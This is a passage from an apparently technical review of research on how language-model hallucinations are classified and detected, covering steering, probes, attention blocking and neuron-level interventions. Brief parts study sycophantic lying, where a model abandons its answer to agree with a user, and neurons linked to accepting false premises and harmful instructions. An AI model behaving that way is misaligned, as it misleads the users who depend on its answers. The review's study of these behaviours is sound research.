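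Temperature can't be the whole explanation. Simhi and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 questions with higher temperatures, more tries, longer answers and different worked examples, and on average 92 to 94 percent of the labels agreed between any two versions. Agreement was lowest, at about 80 percent, when they removed the worked examples. This suggests the labels depend more on how the researchers present the question than on how often they repeat it, though none of these variations reworded the question.

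### Steering as a check on the labels

If the labels are right, an intervention that adds no information should correct errors only where the model already has the knowledge. Simhi and colleagues tested this by steering, which means changing a model's hidden states (the lists of numbers that represent the text inside it) while it runs. They averaged the hidden states behind correct answers, did the same for wrong ones, and moved new hidden states in the direction of the difference:

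new state = old state + α × (average for correct answers − average for errors)

The constant α, which they set to 5, controls the strength of the push. They applied the push to the 48 attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) whose states best separated right answers from wrong ones. Each type of error had its own direction, computed from separate training examples. The table shows the percentage of errors that steering corrected, as a range over four kinds of prompt.

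| Model and dataset | Knowledge absent | Knowledge present |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 4.7–6.6 | 18.1–21.2 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 4.7–7.5 | 13.4–16.8 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 6.2–7.4 | 13.6–18.5 |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 3.9–6.9 | 7.3–13.4 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 2.2–5.4 | 11.2–19.0 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 4.0–6.0 | 12.9–23.2 |

Simhi and colleagues report that steering reduced errors by up to 22 percent where the model had the relevant knowledge and by less than 8 percent where it did not. Steering corrected a larger share of the errors with knowledge in all 24 comparisons. The difference was small in one of them, the Alice and Bob prompt with Gemma on Natural Questions, where steering corrected 7.3 percent of errors with knowledge and 4.9 percent without. Steering made few correct answers wrong, at most 7 percent.

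This is better evidence than the equivalent experiment in the 2024 paper, which used a prompt instead of steering, because the definition of errors despite knowledge involves prompts but not steering. In the 2024 experiment, an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9 to 51 percent of errors where the model had the knowledge, but only 0.8 to 3.2 percent where it did not. The gap is wider than with steering, but the definition nearly guarantees it. Errors despite knowledge are defined as errors that appear under one prompt and not another, so a further change of prompt has a good chance of removing them.

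Still, the steering experiment compares only the easiest questions for a model with the hardest ones. Even if knowledge were a matter of degree, any intervention that slightly raises the probability of right answers would correct more of the answers that were already nearly right. Steering the model on the questions in between could show whether the success rate rises steadily as the number of correct answers goes from zero to six, or jumps at some point. There are already around a thousand such questions for each model and dataset, so this test would not require collecting new data.

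The effect is also small enough to limit the label's use to developers. Steering works more often on errors where the model supposedly has the relevant knowledge, but it still fails on roughly four in five of them, so the label predicts little about whether steering will fix any single error.

In the 2024 paper, Simhi and colleagues also trained a classifier on hidden states to distinguish correct answers, errors where the model has the relevant knowledge, and errors where it lacks it. The classifier was right about 50 percent of the time under the milder prompts and 60 to 70 percent when the prompt contained three wrong answers to other questions, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The hidden states therefore differ somewhat between the types, though the classifier might partly be detecting questions about obscure subjects.

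### Certainty as a second axis

Adding certainty to knowledge gives HACK four categories.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge present** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Knowledge absent** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Simhi and colleagues are most concerned about certainty misalignment, in which a model confidently contradicts what it knows. They measure certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. Each gives a continuous score, so they need a cutoff for what counts as certain. They use equal numbers of errors and correct answers, and choose the cutoff that minimises the errors above it plus the correct answers below it. This is a cautious choice, because a cutoff set to keep errors below it will count fewer errors as confident.

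By this standard, between 9 and 43 percent of errors despite knowledge are confident. These percentages make the problem sound more common than it is, because they leave out errors the models made without the relevant knowledge. Mistral made about ten times as many errors on TriviaQA questions it never got right as on questions it knew. By a rough calculation from the published figures, confident errors despite knowledge were 1 to 2 percent of all its wrong answers on either dataset. They could still matter in medicine or law, where people tend to read confidence as a sign of reliability.

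The share also depends on how certainty is measured. For Mistral on Natural Questions, it is 42.1 percent using the gap between tokens and 20.0 percent using semantic entropy. For the instruction-tuned version, the figures are closer, at 27.2 and 31.2 percent. Tuning also raises the first-token probabilities of errors. About a fifth of the original model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the tuned model's had one of at least 0.9. A fixed cutoff would therefore count many more of the tuned model's errors as confident, so Simhi and colleagues set a separate cutoff for each model.

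To show that confident errors are more than noise, they checked whether the same questions produced such errors under different prompts. When certainty was measured by first-token probability, 40.6 percent of Mistral's confident errors on Natural Questions overlapped between two prompts, compared with 13.6 percent for random sets of errors of the same size. The other models showed similar differences. This shows that certainty is fairly stable across prompts, but any stable property, even the length of the question, would pass the same test.

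Attempts to prevent the errors are more informative. Methods that make a model abstain when its certainty is low did badly on confident errors, which is close to true by definition. Methods that only change the prompt also lost much of their effect on these errors, which the definition does not require. Classifiers that read hidden states remained the most effective, and giving confident errors more weight in training improved their results by a further 1 to 5 percent. Confidence is therefore useful for choosing a remedy, but these results do not show a gap in the scores at the chosen cutoff.

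### Blocking the name in the question

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, classify errors by where the wrong answer came from, rather than by the right answer. In their example, Barack Obama's name often appears near the word "Chicago", so a model that has learned this association may say that he was born there instead of in Honolulu. They call this an associated hallucination. If a model knows nothing about a Brenda Johnston and says that she was born in Portland, the error is an unassociated hallucination, because her name had little to do with the answer.

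They argue that an associated error arises in much the same way as a correct answer, because in both cases the model draws on what it has learned about the subject. Their example of a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago. This is wrong, since he taught law there and studied elsewhere, but their argument still holds because the same association would help a model answer correctly if someone asked where he taught.

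The examples are only illustrations, as the experiments contain no questions about places. Cheang and colleagues took facts from the public database Wikidata and asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B completed 12,293 sentences such as "The name of the father of [person] is". For every wrong answer, the researchers then measured how much it depended on the person's name:

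1. They recorded the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens.
2. They ran the model again while blocking attention from the tokens of the name, so that later positions could not draw on them.
3. They measured how far the probabilities had moved.

The measure is Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions, *P* and *Q*, with their average, *M*:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*), where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)

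KL(*P*, *M*) is the sum, over all tokens *x*, of *P*(*x*) log₂(*P*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)). The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. Suppose a model gives Chicago a probability of 90 percent and Portland 10 percent. If blocking the name reverses these figures, the divergence is 0.53. If it only changes them to 80 and 20 percent, the divergence is about 0.01.

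Cheang and colleagues set the cutoff at the average divergence for correct answers. They call wrong answers above the cutoff associated errors and the rest unassociated errors. LLaMA produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

This cutoff applies only to wrong answers. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, while the taxonomy calls all correct answers "factual associations". Unless the distribution is very lopsided, a large share of the correct answers must fall below that average, and the same rule would call them unassociated if they were wrong. With a lower cutoff, some of the 7,381 errors would move from unassociated to associated. A fairer design would apply the cutoff to correct answers too, which would show whether right and wrong answers differ inside the model when both depend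 on the name to the same degree.

### Checks beyond the labelling step

When Cheang and colleagues blocked attention at different layers (the successive stages of the model's computation), associated errors responded like correct answers and unassociated errors did not. They note that this was expected, because they had used attention blocking to define the groups. As independent checks, they altered the hidden states of the name and of the last token before the answer. These changes also affected correct answers and associated errors strongly, and unassociated errors more weakly.

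The check on the name is not fully independent of the check that blocks attention to it. Later positions receive information about the name through attention, so if blocking that attention hardly changes the answer, altering the name's hidden states is unlikely to change it much either.

Two other measurements depend less on the labelling. The first is the overall size of the name's hidden states, which the model computes before the information travels to the last token. It was nearly the same for correct answers and associated errors, and about 5 percent smaller for unassociated errors in the middle layers. The second is how similar the last token's hidden states are to one another within each group. At layer 25, the average similarity was about 0.2 for correct answers and for associated errors, but 0.5 for unassociated errors, where 1 means identical directions. The higher similarity for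 unassociated errors again follows fairly naturally from their definition. If a name contributes little, the last token's hidden states mostly reflect the sentence template, and the study has only four templates.

The labelling does not, however, require associated errors to resemble correct answers. Both depend on the name, but could have done so in recognisably different ways. The researchers tested this by training classifiers to separate correct answers from each type of error, with 1,000 examples of each. The table gives AUROC for LLaMA, the chance that a classifier ranks a random error above a random correct answer.

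| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The classifiers for associated errors were trained on such errors, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain their poor results. The best score, 0.69, is clearly above guessing but too low to be of much practical use. Checking whether repeated answers agree does no better on associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.84 on unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, and much less whether its answer is true. That is a reasonable reading for the two models and four kinds of fact they tested.

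After LLaMA was trained to refuse questions that led to unassociated errors, it refused 82 percent of new questions of that type. It also refused 28 percent of the questions that led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5 percent it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. When it was trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33 percent of new questions that led to them. These results are a practical consequence of the overlap, and they don't follow from the definition, since the labelling involved no training.

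### Is it only fame?

The last row of the detection table uses only Wikipedia page views, with no access to the model. This measure of popularity separates unassociated errors from correct answers almost as well as the classifiers that use the model's hidden states. It fails on associated errors, and the classifiers nearly fail on them too. Unassociated and associated errors might therefore be little more than errors about obscure people and errors about famous people.

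Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by popularity. The outcomes for LLaMA in the lowest and highest groups were as follows.

| Popularity | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Popularity does not fully predict whether an error is labeled associated or unassociated. Even in the most popular group, only about 29 percent of errors are associated, compared with about 1 percent in the least popular group.

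Popularity may be more than a rival explanation, because it could cause the difference that blocking attention detects. Models are trained on more text about famous people, and Cheang and colleagues suggest that this gives them stronger internal representations of those people. But the amount of text about a person varies smoothly, so fame could just as well produce a smooth range of dependence on the name, with no natural place to divide it. A good test would be to compare the two types of error among people with similar page views. If the classifiers could still distinguish unassociated errors about famous people from correct answers about equally famous people, they would be detecting something besides fame.

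The four relations also need matching, because dates and names may respond differently when the researchers block the subject. A person's name can reveal their nationality, which helps the model guess a parent's first name, so an answer could depend heavily on the name without the model knowing anything about that person. Such guesses do not seem to be the main source of associated errors, since obscure people's names can be just as revealing, yet the least popular group has almost no associated errors.

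### Do the schemes pick out the same errors?

The rules for "knows but errs", "associated" and "recoverable by rewording" can classify the same error differently. The semantic illusions in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* are recoverable errors, and the rest of its hallucinations are confabulations. Invented cases show where the rules differ. In the first three cases, a model says that Obama was born in Chicago, and blocking his name changes the probabilities a great deal.

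| Case | Knowledge, by HACK's test | Blocking the name | Rewording the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Honolulu" in all six tries, "Chicago" under another prompt | Present | Associated | Semantic illusion |
| "Chicago" in all six tries, "Honolulu" for one rewording | Absent | Associated | Semantic illusion |
| "Chicago" every time, however anyone asks | Absent | Associated | Confabulation |
| "Portland" for Brenda Johnston every time | Absent | Unassociated | Confabulation |

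An error that HACK classifies as occurring despite knowledge will usually be a semantic illusion, because the model has already given the right answer to a different prompt. The reverse doesn't hold, because for the typical semantic illusion, the model answered only 13 to 17 percent of the variants correctly. At those rates, six independent tries would all fail 33 to 43 percent of the time, and HACK would classify the model as lacking the knowledge. All six would almost never succeed, so most of the remaining cases would fall into the intermediate group that HACK excludes.

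The published totals also make it likely that the correct answers to many questions in HACK's "absent" category could be recovered. Of the TriviaQA questions that Llama didn't answer correctly in all six attempts, it got 90 percent wrong every time, which on its own suggests that missing knowledge is by far the main problem. But Kim and colleagues recovered the correct answer for 62 percent of errors by varying the wording, instructions and decoding. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Kim and colleagues used a different selection of questions and a second model.

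Whether an error depends on the name in the question is separate from whether the model has the relevant knowledge. In the third case, the model strongly associates Obama with Chicago and may never have learned where he was born. Cheang and colleagues would correctly find that its internal activity resembles recall, but the model would be recalling the wrong thing. An error can also be unassociated even when the model knows the answer. If a prompt full of wrong answers leads the model to copy one of them, the name in the question may contribute very little.

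A failure to produce an answer is also weak evidence that the model has not encoded it, as Simhi and colleagues acknowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts a model has not encoded from those it has encoded but fails to recall. Models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts in the test, but could not directly recall 26 to 34 percent. Letting them reason before answering reduced the recall failures to 11 or 12 percent. Such failures made up more than 70 percent of GPT-5.2's errors. For models like these, a "knowledge absent" category based on six short answers would consist largely of facts the model has encoded.

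Small models more often lack the relevant knowledge. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not encoded fell from 85 percent at one billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion, while failed recall caused a growing share of the errors. HACK's main experiments used models with seven to nine billion parameters, so its label may fit those models better than it fits frontier models.

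No study appears to have labelled one set of answers under all three schemes. Doing so would take little work, since both Simhi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues used TriviaQA and a Llama model of the same size, and blocking attention takes one extra run per answer. The most useful cases would be associated errors on questions that the model never gets right. If steering works because the model knows the answer, it should fail on these errors even though their hidden states look like those of correct answers. If steering corrects them as often as it corrects errors on known questions, then its success depends on the model having learned something about the subject, and HACK's test for knowing the answer has been measuring that indirectly.

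## Whether one internal signal covers different error types

To steer models away from errors, Simhi and colleagues computed one direction in the hidden states for errors made despite knowledge and another for errors made without it. They didn't establish whether a single direction would have worked for both. If all types of error produce the same signal in the hidden states, one detector could catch them all. Different signals would mean that the types differ in more than their labels. Researchers usually check whether errors share a signal by training a probe on one set of errors and testing it on another.

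### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each of the several thousand numbers in a hidden state, *h*₁ to *h*_d, by a weight, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

probability that the answer is correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*_d*h*_d + *b*

To find the weights, researchers record the hidden state for each of many answers they have already marked right or wrong. A program then adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the marks as well as possible. The weights define a direction, and the score *s* measures how far a hidden state lies along it.

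Suppose that a hidden state had only two numbers, and that invented facts lowered the first and reasoning slips lowered the second. A probe trained on invented facts would put all its weight on the first number, so it would do no better than guessing on reasoning slips, with an AUROC of 0.5. If both error types lowered the first number, the probe would also detect reasoning slips. If reasoning slips raised the first number, the AUROC would fall below 0.5, because the probe would rank the slips as more likely to be correct than the right answers.

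Whether a probe trained on one error type detects another doesn't show conclusively whether the two types share an internal signal. The probe can transfer because wrong answers are longer than right ones in both datasets, which is unrelated to how the errors arose. It can also fail to transfer because it learned a quirk of its training set and missed a signal that both types share.

### Seven tasks, seven directions

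Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on three models with four to eight billion parameters. Their seven datasets covered general factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ) and arithmetic word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). The models answered the questions, a model judge marked the answers, and the probes took the hidden state at the end of each answer as input.

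Probes transferred among the three factual datasets. Most other combinations led to a large drop in performance, and the biology and arithmetic datasets were isolated from the rest. Training on six tasks and testing on the seventh did not solve the problem, nor did replacing the probe with a set of sixteen small neural networks.

Azizian and colleagues compared the directions themselves using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs of probes scored below 0.5, but the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions scored above 0.7. They also trained sparse probes, which can use only some of the numbers in the hidden state. Most pairs of these probes had less than 15 percent of their numbers in common.

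"Orthogonal" is too strong a word. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and even 0.3 would be a substantial resemblance, because two random directions in a space this large typically have a cosine of about 0.01. The sparse probes are also weak evidence, because many numbers in a hidden state carry nearly the same information and a sparse probe uses only a few of them. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, listed the twenty most useful numbers five times, leaving out a different part of the data each time. Only four numbers made all five lists even though the task was the same, so little overlap between two different tasks is unsurprising.

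The practical problem remains even if the directions are not quite at right angles. Azizian and colleagues tried to keep a detector from approving more than 30 percent of the wrong answers on a task it had not seen. Their most cautious method approved only 9 percent on average, but it recognised only 24 percent of the correct answers.

### A shared direction that separate training misses

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that two tasks may share a direction even if a probe trained on one fails on the other, because training on a single task doesn't favor a signal that works everywhere over one that works only on that task. They propose that the same hidden states contain both general and narrow directions.

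The main tests used Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of true and false statements: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But it did little better than guessing (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all five kinds and the sycophantic lies together performed well on every one.

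This shows that one detector can cover very different falsehoods if its training data include them, but not that the model has one signal for them all. In the two-number example, a probe trained on both invented facts and reasoning slips would put weight on both numbers and catch both types, even though the types share no signal. The steering results are consistent with a general direction that combines separate signals in this way. Pushing hidden states along a domain's own direction made the model favour correct answers, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse.

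Ying and colleagues also looked for the narrow directions by removing four general directions from the hidden states and then training new probes on each domain. These probes still worked in their own domain but dropped towards chance in the others. Some of the information that distinguishes true from false is therefore specific to a domain.

Training can also change how much of their internal signal two kinds of falsehood share. Probes trained on ordinary statements detected the 70B model's sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 before post-training (the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant) and 0.62 afterwards. A boundary between two types might be real in one version of a model and much fainter in another.

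In the same paper, ordinary cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two probes, explained 56 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred. This low figure is a reason not to read much into the angles that Azizian and colleagues report. A version that gives more weight to directions in which the test data vary explained 98 percent. That result is less impressive than it looks, because the adjusted measure is mathematically the correlation between the scores that two probes give to the same test items. If one probe is nearly perfect on those items, any probe that agrees with it must also do well.

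### Changing the prompt, the dataset or the author

A transfer result for HACK, the taxonomy based on knowledge and certainty, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Simhi and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate correct answers from errors a model makes despite knowing the answer. They trained each classifier on errors provoked by one kind of prompt, such as the nervous persona or the story about Alice and Bob, and tested it on errors provoked by another. With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, performance was within 5 percent of a classifier trained on the target prompt. They conclude that the same mechanism produces these errors whatever the prompt.

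The result is compatible with the failures across tasks because only the text before the question varied, while the model, dataset and error type stayed the same. Some questions produced errors under both prompts, so unless the researchers kept these out of the test, a classifier could have recognised a question it had already seen. Even without this overlap, transfer between prompts would show only that the category is consistent across them. To show that it differs from errors made when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, Simhi and colleagues would have to apply the same classifiers to those errors.

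Lee and colleagues come closest to asking whether error types explain the failures across datasets. They had three models read questions or dialogues paired with a correct or a hallucinated response. For each dataset they averaged the hidden states of each group and took the difference:

mean shift = average for hallucinated responses − average for correct responses

Scoring responses along this single direction gave an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.952 for a well-tuned probe on the whole hidden state, so one direction carries most of the signal. Lee and colleagues also report that detection fell to 0.499 when they removed the direction. That drop was inevitable, because removing the direction gives the two groups the same average in every direction, and logistic regression then fits its training data best with every weight at zero.

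The directions for different datasets had an average cosine similarity of only 0.12. To find out why, Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, into two halves with different question categories. The directions for the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.85. The researchers infer that the low similarity between datasets is due more to different types of hallucination, each with its own direction, than to quirks of the datasets.

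But the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a question format, a style of answer and a method of construction, so a direction that reflected only those quirks would give the same high cosine. The paper's pilot study suggests that these quirks matter, because changing who wrote the answers made the direction useless even within the same dataset. With one Qwen model, the AUROC on TruthfulQA's paired responses was 0.943. When Lee and colleagues applied the mean shift from those responses to answers the model had written itself, the AUROC was 0.477.

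| What changed between training and test | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt before the question | Simhi and colleagues | Transfer with a loss under 5 percent |
| Question category in TruthfulQA | Lee and colleagues | Cosine 0.85 |
| Dataset | Lee and colleagues | Cosine 0.12 |
| Task | Azizian and colleagues | Transfer among factual datasets, mostly failure elsewhere |
| Author of the answers | Lee and colleagues | AUROC 0.477 |

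None of these comparisons varies only the error type. A mathematics dataset may contain more reasoning slips than a trivia dataset, but it also has different words, longer answers and more steps. So there is good evidence that probes don't transfer across tasks, but not for the stronger claim that error types have separate signals.

### Looking for predefined types

Other researchers start with a list of error types and look for each one in the model's activations. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) tests responses with deliberately introduced faults. The researchers took correct responses, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438," and changed the number, swapped in a different question, repeated the response with conflicting answers, or cut it short. They ran the results through Llama 3.1 8B and computed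 three summary statistics from its activations. The hidden score and matrix entropy measure how widely the hidden states spread, and the attention score measures how much each token attends to itself. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer for the most severe version of each fault, across questions on multiplication, history and counting.

| Fault | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
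|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Irrelevant response | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Incoherent response | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Incomplete response | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Yeats and colleagues suggest that existing taxonomies may correspond to the geometry of hidden states. Matrix entropy ranks every incoherent response above the correct ones, while the hidden score ranks nearly all of them below. However, the incoherent responses were constructed to be long and repetitive, and the incomplete ones are short. Matrix entropy tends to rise with the number of tokens, so length alone could explain both its 1.00 on incoherent responses and its 0.39 on incomplete ones. These results show that the two statistics respond to different features of a text, but a word count might detect two of the four faults nearly as well.

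Plain wrong numbers are closest to what most people mean by a hallucination, and the hidden score detected them less well when the questions covered several subjects. Its AUROC was 0.92 on multiplication alone but 0.57 on all three subjects together, because the subjects differed from one another more than right answers differed from wrong ones. Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each response with copies in which the number was slightly higher or lower. That raised the AUROC to 0.96 even for the smallest errors, so the information had been present but obscured by the larger differences between subjects.

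### Three types in a small model

A more ambitious taxonomy defines its types by geometry from the start. Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, examined the fixed vectors that eleven models assign to tokens and found that they form clusters. The paper predicts three kinds of failure:

- **Centre drift:** with little context to go on, the model drifts towards generic words.
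- **Wrong-well convergence:** the model settles on a coherent cluster that doesn't fit the context.
- **Coverage gap:** the prompt calls for a combination of ideas that no cluster supports.

This first study showed that the clusters exist but did not establish that errors fall into them. In *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, Korun (2026) then tried to induce each failure in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Prompts for centre drift were nearly empty, such as "The". Prompts for wrong-well convergence were ambiguous, such as "The bank announced record levels of", and those for coverage gaps were strings of obscure technical terms. Korun used fifteen prompts of each type and ran the whole experiment twenty times, with different random choices during generation.

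The fixed vectors of the generated tokens were longer for coverage gaps than for wrong-well convergence by a statistically significant margin in 18 of 20 runs, and longer than for centre drift in 13. Centre drift and wrong-well convergence differed significantly from each other in only two. Korun attributes the longer vectors for coverage gaps partly to vocabulary, since technical prompts lead to rarer words, which have longer vectors. In the hidden states, which reflect what the model is computing, coverage gaps had the shortest vectors in 19 runs, but the difference from centre drift was significant in only four.

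The experiment also assigned error types by prompt, so anything GPT-2 wrote after "The" counted as centre drift, whether or not it was false. The one successful separation may therefore show only that GPT-2 gives obscure continuations to obscure prompts.

A follow-up shows that such results can be fragile. Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, first rescaled the hidden states so that a few dominant directions no longer obscured the rest. With the original fifteen prompts per type, an entropy measure then differed significantly among the types in 90 percent of runs. With thirty more varied prompts per type, that fell to 5 percent. The twenty runs had not revealed the problem because they all used the same prompts, so any peculiarity of those prompts affected every run.

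For the same reason, counting tokens instead of prompts exaggerates the evidence. Fifteen prompts with sixty tokens each give 900 measurements, but tokens in one continuation resemble each other, so only the fifteen prompts count as independent cases. In the earlier experiment, Korun found that treating the tokens as independent inflated the rate of significant results by a factor of 4 to 16.

One measure, how closely a hidden state matches its nearest cluster, still separated error types after the move to thirty prompts, though weakly. Wrong-well convergence scored higher than coverage gaps in all twenty runs, and the difference was significant in eight of them after correction for multiple comparisons. Of the other two pairs, one differed significantly in three runs and the other in one. Coverage gaps are hard to tell from centre drift on this measure, so which type stands apart depends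 on the measure used. Larger models may separate the types more clearly, as Korun predicts, but these experiments can't show that.

### Near-perfect within a dataset, chance across datasets

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) reports the sharpest contrast between detecting errors within one domain and across several. It distinguishes unfaithfulness (ignoring the supplied documents), confabulation (inventing institutions, definitions or mechanisms) and factual error (wrong details in an otherwise suitable answer). A separate sentence encoder converts the question and answer into vectors, so any signal comes from the text alone, not from the internal state of the model that made the error.

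Marín subtracts the question's vector from the answer's and averages the resulting directions over a set of good answers. A new answer gets a high score if it lies in roughly that direction from its question. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of datasets.

| Good answers taken from | Tested on HaluEval questions | Tested on HaluEval dialogues | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
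| HaluEval questions | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| HaluEval dialogues | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

The average across datasets is 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Marín suggests that this is because benchmark designers often produce hallucinations by asking a model to make something up, which changes how the model writes. A detector would then learn the style of a particular set of fabrications. This is a good explanation for HaluEval, but people wrote the false answers in TruthfulQA, so it can't explain all the results in the table.

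As a contrast, Marín wrote confabulations by hand for 142 questions on finance, medicine and law, for example that FDIC stands for "Federal Department of Inflation Control". A single direction detected them in all three fields, with an AUROC of 0.96. But the good answers all came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the detector may have learned to distinguish a person's writing from a model's, which is the same kind of artefact that Marín finds in the benchmarks.

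The evidence on factual errors is also mixed. The angle between question and answer gave an AUROC of 0.478 on TruthfulQA, so Marín concludes that this method can't detect factual errors. But the directional score reached 0.76 on the same dataset. Either the method can detect some factual errors, or the 0.76 comes from the way people phrased the false answers.

### What a separable cluster does not prove

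Two error types may form separate clusters in a model's hidden states because of some difference other than the error itself, most obviously topic. When Azizian and colleagues plotted hidden states, the points grouped mainly by task and only secondarily by whether the answer was right. Clusters caused by topic should also appear among correct answers, so plotting correct answers alongside the errors is an easy way to check for this.

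How often a person or thing appears in the training text can have the same effect. In the study by Cheang and colleagues, page views identified unassociated errors almost as well as hidden states did, and rare words may have a similar effect in the GPT-2 experiments.

Wording is a subtler confound because a probe can score very well while relying on it. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the probes were almost perfect on these statements from layer 4. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," their AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, so they consistently scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. This would happen if the probes responded to whether the city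 and country belong together and ignored "not".

In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. Affirmative and negated statements would therefore seem to need separate detectors at layer 7 but to share a signal at a later layer. The right layer also depends on the task, since probes for arithmetic and for counting over long lists became accurate in much later layers than those for simple facts. Poulis and colleagues found that even an instruction to assess whether a statement is correct changed the probe directions. Any claim that two error types have different signals should therefore hold across many layers and more than one prompt.

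Common control experiments catch only some of these problems. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the labels, their probes fell to chance, which shows that the probes weren't memorising noise. They also tried to detect hallucinations from length alone and reached at most 0.61. Neither control would reveal a probe that had learned the style in which a dataset's designers wrote false answers.

A better design would compare two types of natural errors that one model makes on the same kinds of questions, about people or topics of similar popularity. Researchers would train a probe to separate correct answers from the first type of error, then test it on the second. They would repeat this with a second dataset and also test transfer within each type. Error type would explain the results if probes transferred between datasets for the same type but failed between types in the same dataset. The refusal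 training by Cheang and colleagues covers part of this design. With the task held fixed, refusals learned on unassociated errors carried over to associated errors no more than to correct answers. But this could equally be a failure to transfer from obscure people to famous ones.

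## Shared neurons, circuits and training causes

A probe can show that a signal accompanies an error, but not that the signal helps cause it. To test whether different-looking errors share a cause, researchers have to change something inside the model and recount each type of error. Several teams have started with individual neurons, because a neuron's value is easy to scale or set to zero while the model runs.

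### The H-Neurons claim

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network. It expands the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, called neurons, and combines them into an update to the hidden state. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) reported that fewer than one in a thousand of these neurons are enough to predict whether a model's answer is false.

They sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions and kept 1,000 questions with ten correct answers and 1,000 with ten wrong ones. GPT-4o marked the words that carried the answer. At those words, and separately at the filler around them, the researchers measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer:

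contribution of neuron *j* = size of the update from neuron *j* alone / size of the layer's whole update

They then trained a linear probe on these contributions, with an added penalty of λ(|*θ*₁| + |*θ*₂| + …), where *θ*ⱼ is the weight on neuron *j*. A weight stays at zero unless changing it improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty, so nearly all the weights are zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. They chose the λ that gave the best combination of the probe's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA score with the selected neurons suppressed. The second criterion favours neurons that can be suppressed without the model getting more trivia questions wrong.

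On new TriviaQA answers, half of them false, these probes were right 70 to 83.6 percent of the time, compared with 56 to 68 percent for probes on the same number of random neurons. In five of six models, they also worked on a different kind of error, invented answers about things that don't exist, such as the maker of a fictional medicine called "volor pri octacap". Accuracy was 72 to 97 percent in those five models and 43 percent in the sixth, Llama 3.1 8B. But the right response to such a question is to decline it, so the probes may partly have been distinguishing answers from refusals.

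Next, Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-Neurons' values by a factor between 0 and 3. This time they measured compliance instead of false trivia answers. A model complied if it accepted a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), followed a misleading document, abandoned a correct answer when a user doubted it, or obeyed a harmful instruction. Compliance generally rose with the factor, though some curves dipped in places. The average increase per unit was about 3.0 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones.

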